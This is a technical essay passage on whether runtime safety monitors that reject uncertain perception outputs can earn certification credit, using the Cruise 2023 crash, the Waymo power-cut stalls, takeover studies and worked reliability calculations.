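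The rule also delays the response to real errors. A monitor that rejects 80% of wrong outputs, independently in each frame, rejects the first three in a row only 51% of the time. A graded response avoids some of this delay. The car could ease off the accelerator at the first rejection, which does little harm if the rejection is false, and brake only if the rejections continue.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

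On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her. Its actions after the impact caused much of the harm. The times come from Exponent's analysis and from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combines the published timelines.

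| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her along |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel's rotation does not match the others and orders a stop |
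| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car either pulled over or stayed put after a collision, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. A frontal impact with a person would have led to an emergency stop. The software located the impact using its record of where objects had been just before. The woman was lying low on the road and the lidar units detected little more than her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. It therefore chose to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error caused the software to treat its position as unacceptable.

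Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and Koopman treats it as a case of functional insufficiency. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as it would a pedestrian, so uncertainty about the woman's class did not cause the dragging. The designers had been less cautious about uncertain locations, and the software chose the wrong fallback because it had the wrong location. A check on wheel rotation, which did not depend on recognising anyone, eventually stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

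The industry calls the state that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term is too strong, since it means only a stable, stopped condition and the risk need not be minimal. He argues that the car should have waited briefly after the collision for its remote staff, who connected within five seconds but found it already moving. He also suggests that the design may have been a response to heavy criticism of Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic.

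Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so at those rates the chance of at least one such collision was about 5% to 40%, and the company could easily have driven that far without discovering the problem.

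### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars waited for remote assistants who could not answer quickly enough. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a remote assistant's confirmation before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new.

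Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had little trouble at first, but at about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed down. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, although some had other causes, such as congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops.

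According to the city, the delays also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. First responders moved at least four cars themselves, but Waymo knew of only two. Most of the reports came after Waymo had suspended its service, because cancelling rides does not clear cars from the road.

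In March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If all 70 are on duty and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can handle 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, if each car asks once an hour, the operators receive about 50 requests a minute. But if 829 cars ask at once, the last one waits about six minutes. As with the successive frames above, the calculation for an ordinary day assumes that requests are independent, which is no longer true in a power cut because every car has the same reason to ask.

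The same event can also weaken the fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, which cars need to reach their remote assistants. Stalled cars then blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

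Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports a company director's statement that cars there no longer need to ask for help at dark signals. This removes the queue of requests, but also the human check on the car's decision. In support of the change, Waymo notes that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. That total is weak evidence of how the cars perform without human confirmation, because it does not separate the cars that decided alone from those that had a person's confirmation.

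The two companies' mistakes suggest that whether a car should move or wait depends on the situation. After a collision, waiting a few seconds does little harm, and it could have spared the woman much of her injury. At a dark junction in a city-wide emergency, long waits blocked an ambulance. A car should therefore wait only a limited time for an answer and have a further fallback, such as parking out of the way, if nobody replies. That fallback must not depend on the judgement the car was unsure about.

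### People as the fallback

A person who takes over needs time to notice the request, understand the situation and act. Exponent estimates that attentive people who are already driving respond on average in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to a hazard they expect, and in about 2 to 3 seconds to an unexpected one at night. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments on automated driving in 2019 and found that drivers took a little under 3 seconds on average to take over, and longer if they were holding a phone or other device. Many of those experiments presented an urgent hazard. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton without such urgency, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers roughly 800 metres in 26 seconds. Designers who plan for the average leave slower drivers without enough time, and a driver may resume control without understanding the danger.

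Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. The operator in Tempe had a similar task, with a phone at hand. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging, which is plausible because anyone in the car would have felt the impact. A person is a much weaker safeguard against errors that give no such signal. The human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires has the same weakness.

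More frequent requests keep people busy, but people may learn to ignore alarms, a well-known problem in hospitals called alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported estimates that 85% to 99% of alarm signals needed no clinical intervention. Staff who face so many false alarms may turn down the volume, respond late or switch the alarms off. A monitor that rejects more readily can therefore prevent fewer errors in use, even if it catches more in a test. People also give wrong answers. In Austin, for example, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that the school bus ahead had no active signals.

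Handover works better when the machine can request help before acting and wait for a response. In 2021 Michael Kam and colleagues tested this with the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot on synthetic models of the vaginal cuff, the opening at the top of the vagina that surgeons sew shut after removing the womb. The robot estimated how likely each planned stitch was to succeed. If its confidence was high, it placed the stitch by itself, and otherwise it prompted the operator to adjust the position. It placed about 85% of stitches correctly when it worked alone, and about 98% when the operator intervened in roughly a quarter of them. The robot paused between stitches, when waiting did no harm, and the synthetic tissue could not bleed.

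## Whether rejection can count towards certification

A developer may point to a safety monitor as a reason to accept a classifier that is not accurate enough by itself. The monitor counts towards certification if the assessor agrees to leave some of the classifier's errors out of the risk calculation because the monitor rejects them. For that, six premises have to hold:

1. The component has a stated limit for dangerous errors.
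2. The monitor rejects a known share of them.
3. The monitor and the classifier do not fail together.
4. The monitor rejects that share throughout the operational design domain.
5. Each rejection leads to a safe fallback in time.
6. Rejections are rare enough for people to use the machine.

### A limit for dangerous errors

Developers set the limit by working backwards from the harm the machine may cause. They need a list of the misclassifications that can hurt somebody and a maximum rate for each. They should also examine how the errors are distributed, as Zoppi (2022) does, and not just count them, because ten wrong outputs in a row can blind a robot for a second, while ten scattered over a day may have no effect.

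Patel and Jung also want a separate target for missed objects. When a car's monitor rejects a correct detection, the planning software never receives that object. A stricter threshold therefore lets through fewer incorrect detections but causes more missed objects.

Ferreira and colleagues doubt that anyone can set such limits properly yet. Certifying a perception component together with its monitor requires knowing how perception errors affect the safety of the whole system, which they call an unsolved problem. If a car misses a pedestrian in one frame, for example, the error may be harmless because the tracking software still has the person's position from the previous frame. Developers can get around this by counting every missed pedestrian as dangerous, but the limit then becomes stricter. They can also make the task easier. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*,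 by Burton and Herd, suggests requiring a pedestrian detector to find all obstacles, human or not, although the car would then make more needless stops.

### The share that the monitor rejects

Counting rejection towards certification requires a cautious lower bound on the monitor's sensitivity, the share of dangerous errors it rejects. By the formula for error-free trials, the monitor must reject 299 independent dangerous errors without missing any to show 99% sensitivity with 95% confidence. A classifier that makes one such error in 100,000 decisions needs about 30 million decisions to produce that many. Developers can collect errors faster by staging difficult scenes, but then they choose the mix of errors themselves.

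Someone also has to determine which outputs were wrong. Salako and Muhammad require a rule for this that does not depend on the monitor's own score. Their method assumes that the resulting labels are correct, even when they come from simulations. They analyse each set of conditions and each software version separately.

*Beyond Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes a model with a second output to deal with the confident errors that a threshold misses. This output is a flag meant to mark only confidently correct predictions as trustworthy, but the model has to learn when to raise it, so the flag can be wrong too. Confident errors do not invalidate the premise, because a fair test counts each one as a miss, which lowers the measured sensitivity. However, they limit how high the sensitivity can be, and a test set with too few of them will not show that limit.

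### Failing together

Suppose a classifier is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and its monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors. A wrong output then gets through once in 100,000 decisions. If 5% of the classifier's errors involve a kind of object missing from both training sets, and the monitor misses all of these but still only 1 in 100 of the rest, wrong outputs get through about six times as often.

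This could easily happen with SPROUT, the monitor that combines several uncertainty measures. Six of its nine measures need training data to be set up, and Khokhar and colleagues' sample code uses the same half of the data to train the classifier and to set up the measures.

Developers can look for shared blind spots by withholding some inputs from all the training data and checking whether the monitor notices them. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes such a test for combinations of features. For example, developers might train a landing system on dry runways by day and night but on wet runways only by day, then test it on a wet runway at night.

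Programs developed separately can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test cases on 27 versions of a program that students had written independently. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle. Similarly, a monitor with its own design and data can fail in the same conditions as the classifier, such as low sun or dense fog.

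However, the developer does not have to assume independence, because the measured sensitivity already includes any shared failures that occur in the test data. If the test data come from the same recordings as the training data, they may lack the same objects, and the results will not reveal the gap. Test data from another source help, and so does a monitor that relies on a different physical principle. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of comparing a distance from lidar with one from a stereo camera.

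### The same share in every condition

Because an average can hide a poor result in rain, the claimed sensitivity has to hold in each condition that could lower it.

Testing each condition requires a lot of data. To show 99% sensitivity in 20 conditions, with 95% confidence that all 20 claims are true, a developer can allow each claim only a 0.25% chance of being wrong. That takes 597 dangerous errors per condition without a miss, or almost 12,000 in total.

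According to Patel and Jung, if a threshold fails in rain, the developer can choose a separate threshold for rain, exclude rain from the domain, or add a check elsewhere in the system. A separate threshold only works if the car can detect rain, and mistakes in detecting it also count against the limit. If there are too few data to decide, the developer has to treat the condition as unverified.

The hardest objection to answer is that no list of conditions is complete. Burton and Herd give three reasons to doubt a detector of unfamiliar inputs. If developers have no complete definition of a pedestrian, they cannot say exactly which inputs are unfamiliar. Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so there is little evidence that the detector works. And it is often unclear how many of the classifier's failures such inputs cause.

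They propose restricting where the machine works and continuing to collect evidence once it is in use. The developer can relax the restrictions if experience supports the original assumptions, but may have to take the machine out of service if experience contradicts them. This is realistic for a robot that inspects one plant with known lighting and equipment, but much less so for a car that drives through a whole city.

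### A fallback that works in time

If a monitor rejects 99% of dangerous errors but the fallback succeeds only 95% of the time, the machine handles about 94% of them. About 6% can then still do harm, not just the 1% the monitor misses.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to report such evidence for driverless vehicles. The fallback must finish within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. For each claim, the developer states the driving conditions, the kind of fault and the scene. The developer also reports where the vehicle stopped, how often the fallback succeeded (with a confidence interval), and how long the vehicle took to detect the problem, start the fallback and reach a stable stop.

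A proposed scale, which is not part of ISO 26262, grades fallbacks from T0 (a seamless transition) to T3 (no achievable fallback). The grade claimed for the design is compared with the grade that tests support. A lorry designed to pull onto the hard shoulder might be graded T1 on most roads. Where roadworks block the shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which may be graded T2. The developer then has to qualify the claim, test further or exclude such roads.

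According to *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), certifying the monitor and controller together as safe would require a detector calibrated to the assumptions behind the controller. For instance, if the controller tolerates a position error of 20 centimetres, the alarm should sound when the error exceeds 20 centimetres, whether or not the image looks unusual. The control software must also account for the fallback's limits.

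Engineers can directly time the brake on a machine with one safe state, such as the saw. A car's developer should claim credit only for the roads and scenes where the fallback has passed its tests.

### Rejections that people can live with

A classifier that makes ten decisions a second makes 360,000 in a ten-hour shift. If every false rejection triggers a fallback, keeping needless fallbacks to one per shift requires a false rejection rate of about 1 in 360,000.

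*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore evaluates a monitor both by how much safety it adds and by how much it reduces availability. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes a statistical guarantee with two parts: the monitor's confidence when it classifies an input as safe or unsafe, and the probability that it can classify a future input confidently. The second part is close to a measure of availability.

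Needless fallbacks matter for certification, although an assessor could object that convenience is the manufacturer's business. They can be dangerous in themselves, and a manufacturer whose robots keep stopping will want to loosen the threshold after certification, so the measured sensitivity would no longer apply.

### Why diagnostic coverage is an imperfect model

IEC 61508 is a precedent because it gives machines credit for detecting their own hardware failures. Monitor sensitivity has the same form as the standard's diagnostic coverage, and Khokhar and colleagues list "coverage" as a synonym for it. If an assessor accepted the comparison, a monitor that rejected 99% of dangerous errors would have high coverage.

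The comparison fails first because a classifier's errors depend entirely on what the camera sees, whereas random hardware failures, such as a memory chip wearing out, hardly depend on it. A monitor might, for example, reject 95% of errors on blurred images but 20% of errors on unfamiliar objects.

| Share of errors from blur | Share from unfamiliar objects | Monitor sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 87.5% |
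| 50% | 50% | 57.5% |

The monitor is the same in both rows, but under IEC 61508 its coverage would fall from low to none when the robot moved to a site with more unfamiliar objects.

Hardware diagnostics can usually compare a result with a known correct answer. A memory test, for example, writes a known pattern and checks that the same pattern comes back. A monitor has no such reference and must infer an error from signs such as a low score or disagreement between networks. If the monitor was trained on the same data as the classifier, those signs may be missing when the classifier is wrong.

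Higher diagnostic coverage can also allow designers to use less redundant hardware, but a good rejection rate for blurred images does not justify leaving out a second brake circuit. Developers can use the formula, but they should report the result separately and not claim the standard's coverage grades for it.

### Working through a limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour

Suppose an inspection robot looks for people ten times a second, is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and 1 error in 100 is dangerous. That gives

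36,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.36 dangerous errors an hour

The developer wants fewer than 10⁻⁷ an hour, the upper bound of safety integrity level 3. The standard's figures concern hardware, so the assessor would first have to agree to apply one to misclassifications. The monitor could then miss at most

10⁻⁷ / 0.36 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷

or about 3 in 10 million dangerous errors. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 11 million independent dangerous errors without a miss. At 0.36 an hour, one robot would take 30 million hours, or some 3,400 years, to produce them. Testing the complete robot against the hourly limit would take just as long, so the monitor saves no testing unless the developer can produce errors faster than they occur in use.

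The calculation is too strict in some ways, because a single wrong output lasting a tenth of a second seldom hurts anyone. Suppose that harm requires at least three dangerous errors in a row. The result then depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If they were, three in a row would occur about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ times an hour, and the robot would meet the limit without a monitor. But neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. If each dangerous error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, errors come in runs that average ten frames, and runs of three or more occur about 0.029 times an hour, which is several hundred million times as often as under independence.

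Other sensors help more reliably. The table adds a laser scanner that fails to stop the robot in 1 of 1,000 such runs, and then a learned monitor that catches 99% of those failures in time. The table assumes that the scanner and monitor fail independently.

| What stands between the error and the person | Dangerous events an hour |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and every dangerous error counts | 0.36 |
| Nothing, but only runs of three or more count | 0.029 |
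| The laser scanner | 0.000029 |
| The scanner and the monitor | 0.0000003 |

The last figure is still three times the limit. To meet the limit, the monitor can miss no more than about 1 run in 290. The developer could demonstrate this with roughly 870 independent runs, which is a large but feasible test.

The safety argument now depends on the scanner and the monitor failing independently. If 1% of runs happen in thick dust that makes both fail, about 0.0003 dangerous events an hour remain, nearly 3,000 times the limit. The designers would do better to keep the robot out of dust, or slow it to a speed at which contact causes no injury, than to improve the monitor's uncertainty measures. They should also make the scanner the main safety function and rely only modestly on the monitor.

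### What the standards say about rejection

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, deals with a case close to rejection. Patel and Jung explain that if an AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space, developers must identify this and report it to the team developing the surrounding system. A monitor can help keep the classifier within that part. The other team then has to decide what fallback the car uses elsewhere.

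ISO 21448 includes an example of a statistical argument, but the example assumes a single environment and does not cover others. A developer who follows it for clear weather still needs a separate argument for rain.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes two relevant designs. In one, a mechanism detects trouble and switches from the AI to another controller. In the other, a supervision function keeps the machine's behaviour within safe limits. If engineers build the supervision function without learned components, they can assess it under existing standards. A monitor that learned its uncertainty measures from data is itself AI within a safety function, so it needs its own justification.

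UL 4600 leaves more room for novel arguments. Shinde and colleagues describe it as a non-prescriptive framework based on evidence, including evidence about fallbacks. A developer can therefore use rejection as evidence, but has to propose and justify the required sensitivity.

In 2019, eleven companies published *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper whose architecture for neural networks has a separate block for uncertainty. Vasudevan, Abdullatif and colleagues (2022) went further in *A Framework to Handle Uncertainties of Machine Learning Models*, proposing to include uncertainty in the hazard analysis of ISO 26262. Their monitor switches control between the system, the driver and a fail-safe, and allows the driver a set transition time. They illustrate this with a lane-keeping system but report no test of how many errors the monitor would catch.

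### Aviation as a comparison

Aircraft software has some of the strictest certification rules, and European aviation was early to plan for learned components. According to Valentin's summary, the 2020 roadmap of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with systems that assist or work with people, planned for 2025, and put fully autonomous commercial flight at 2035. EASA's later guidance has four building blocks: analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the learning process and its data, explainability, and mitigation of the remaining safety risk. A safety monitor fits most naturally into the last block, where it would supplement the assurance of the learning process rather than replace it.

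A second issue of the guidance covers Level 1 and Level 2 applications, which assist people or work with them as a team. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) draws on it in a study of monitors for camera-based landing. The American regulator, the FAA, published a report in 2022 on a similar task, in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the runway and the uncertainty of that estimate. Early in the approach, rejecting a doubtful estimate does little harm, because the aircraft can climb away and try again. There is much less time to do this just before touchdown, so the same monitor should count for less towards certification at that stage.

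The FAA has also proposed three general properties as an alternative to the detailed aviation software standard. Tambon and colleagues explain that these require the intended behaviour to be right, the software to carry it out under foreseeable conditions, and anything extra to do no unacceptable harm. A rejection argument could easily fit this scheme, but the scheme has no checklist, which makes it hard to enforce, and few had adopted it by 2021.

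### Products that withhold answers

Some medical products that use rejection, in the sense of withholding a result, are on the market, though not in any of the four sectors. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis, and staff take new ones or send the patient to a specialist. In the trial behind the decision, it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. It could give a result for 96% of patients, and this figure was reported with the trial, so the regulator could see how often it withheld one.

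ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the European CE mark in 2022. It writes reports by itself only for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists.

In both products, a rejected case goes to a person who has time to look again. IDx-DR also rejects images for poor quality, which is easier to judge than whether a diagnosis is wrong. These approvals are a precedent for a robot that passes doubtful crack images to an engineer, but not much of one for a car that has half a second to react.

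### How much credit a monitor deserves

Khokhar and colleagues regard rejection as the main route to trust. They argue that striving for correct software leads to "a dead end", and that surgeons and drivers are not perfectly correct either, only good enough to be trusted. They say developers should accept that classifiers make mistakes and concentrate on keeping wrong outputs from the rest of the system. Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, likewise present calibration and rejection as a step towards certifiable AI.

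A certifier needs a low rate of harm, not a perfect classifier. But when an output is rejected, safety depends on the fallback, which the SPROUT experiments did not test. SPROUT's sensitivity also varied greatly between datasets, so a developer could not assume that a figure measured on one task would hold for another.

Burton and Herd treat rejection as one part of a larger assurance case. One claim in the case is that monitors and similar measures reduce the effect of known weaknesses. Other claims cover the requirements, the training data, the design, the test results and problems that emerge in operation. The evidence for a monitor has to show which types of error it catches and what proportion of them. If the monitor turns out weaker than expected, the developer can still rely on the other claims, whereas an argument based only on rejection would have no other support.

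A more sceptical view is that uncertainty at runtime should not count towards certification at all. Ferreira and colleagues cite tests in which most detectors of unfamiliar inputs missed many failures and raised many false alarms. One reason is that unfamiliar inputs do not always cause errors, while familiar ones sometimes do. A sceptic could still install such a monitor as a precaution but leave it out of the risk calculation. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* shows how the safety claim could instead rest on a simple guard and its sensor, so that the assessor needs to trust the learned component much less.

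The sceptics are right about large claims, because nobody can test a reduction by a factor of a million and shared failures would probably make it false. But a developer with 299 independent dangerous errors, all rejected and followed by a successful fallback, has real evidence for a smaller claim, a factor of 100 in the conditions tested. Giving no credit for that would discourage developers from adding useful monitors. It would be sensible to cap the credit, as the process industries do when they let an ordinary control system count for a factor of ten at most.

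### What a submission would have to contain

An assessor could check a claim of this size if the developer supplied the following.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Scope | Software versions, operational design domain, and the confusions that count as dangerous |
| Limits | A maximum rate for each dangerous confusion and for missed objects, with the reasoning from harm to limit |
| Rejection rule | The threshold, the data behind it, and the date on which the developer fixed it |
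| Test data | Their source, the number of independent recordings, and proof that neither classifier nor monitor trained on them |
| Results | Dangerous errors rejected and missed in each condition, with confidence bounds, including conditions where the data decide nothing |
| Shared failures | Results on withheld kinds of input, and a list of the sensors, data and software that classifier and monitor share |
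| Fallback | Time from rejection to safe state, the place where the machine ends up, and the success rate in each condition |
| Availability | False rejections and needless fallbacks per hour of normal use |
| Changes | Events that end the claim, and the records that would reveal them |

The order of the work matters as much as its contents. Patel and Jung listed their limits, their predictions and the results that would refute those predictions in a dated record beforehand. An assessor could check such a record. Someone other than the developer should also hold the test data, so that the developer cannot tune the threshold to it.

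The developer also has to state when the claim expires. The monitor needs new tests after the classifier is improved, as well as after the camera is replaced. Suppose retraining removes 90 of every 100 dangerous errors, and these are the easy ones that the monitor used to catch. The machine is now safer, but the monitor may miss most of the remaining errors, so the developer can no longer claim the old sensitivity for it.
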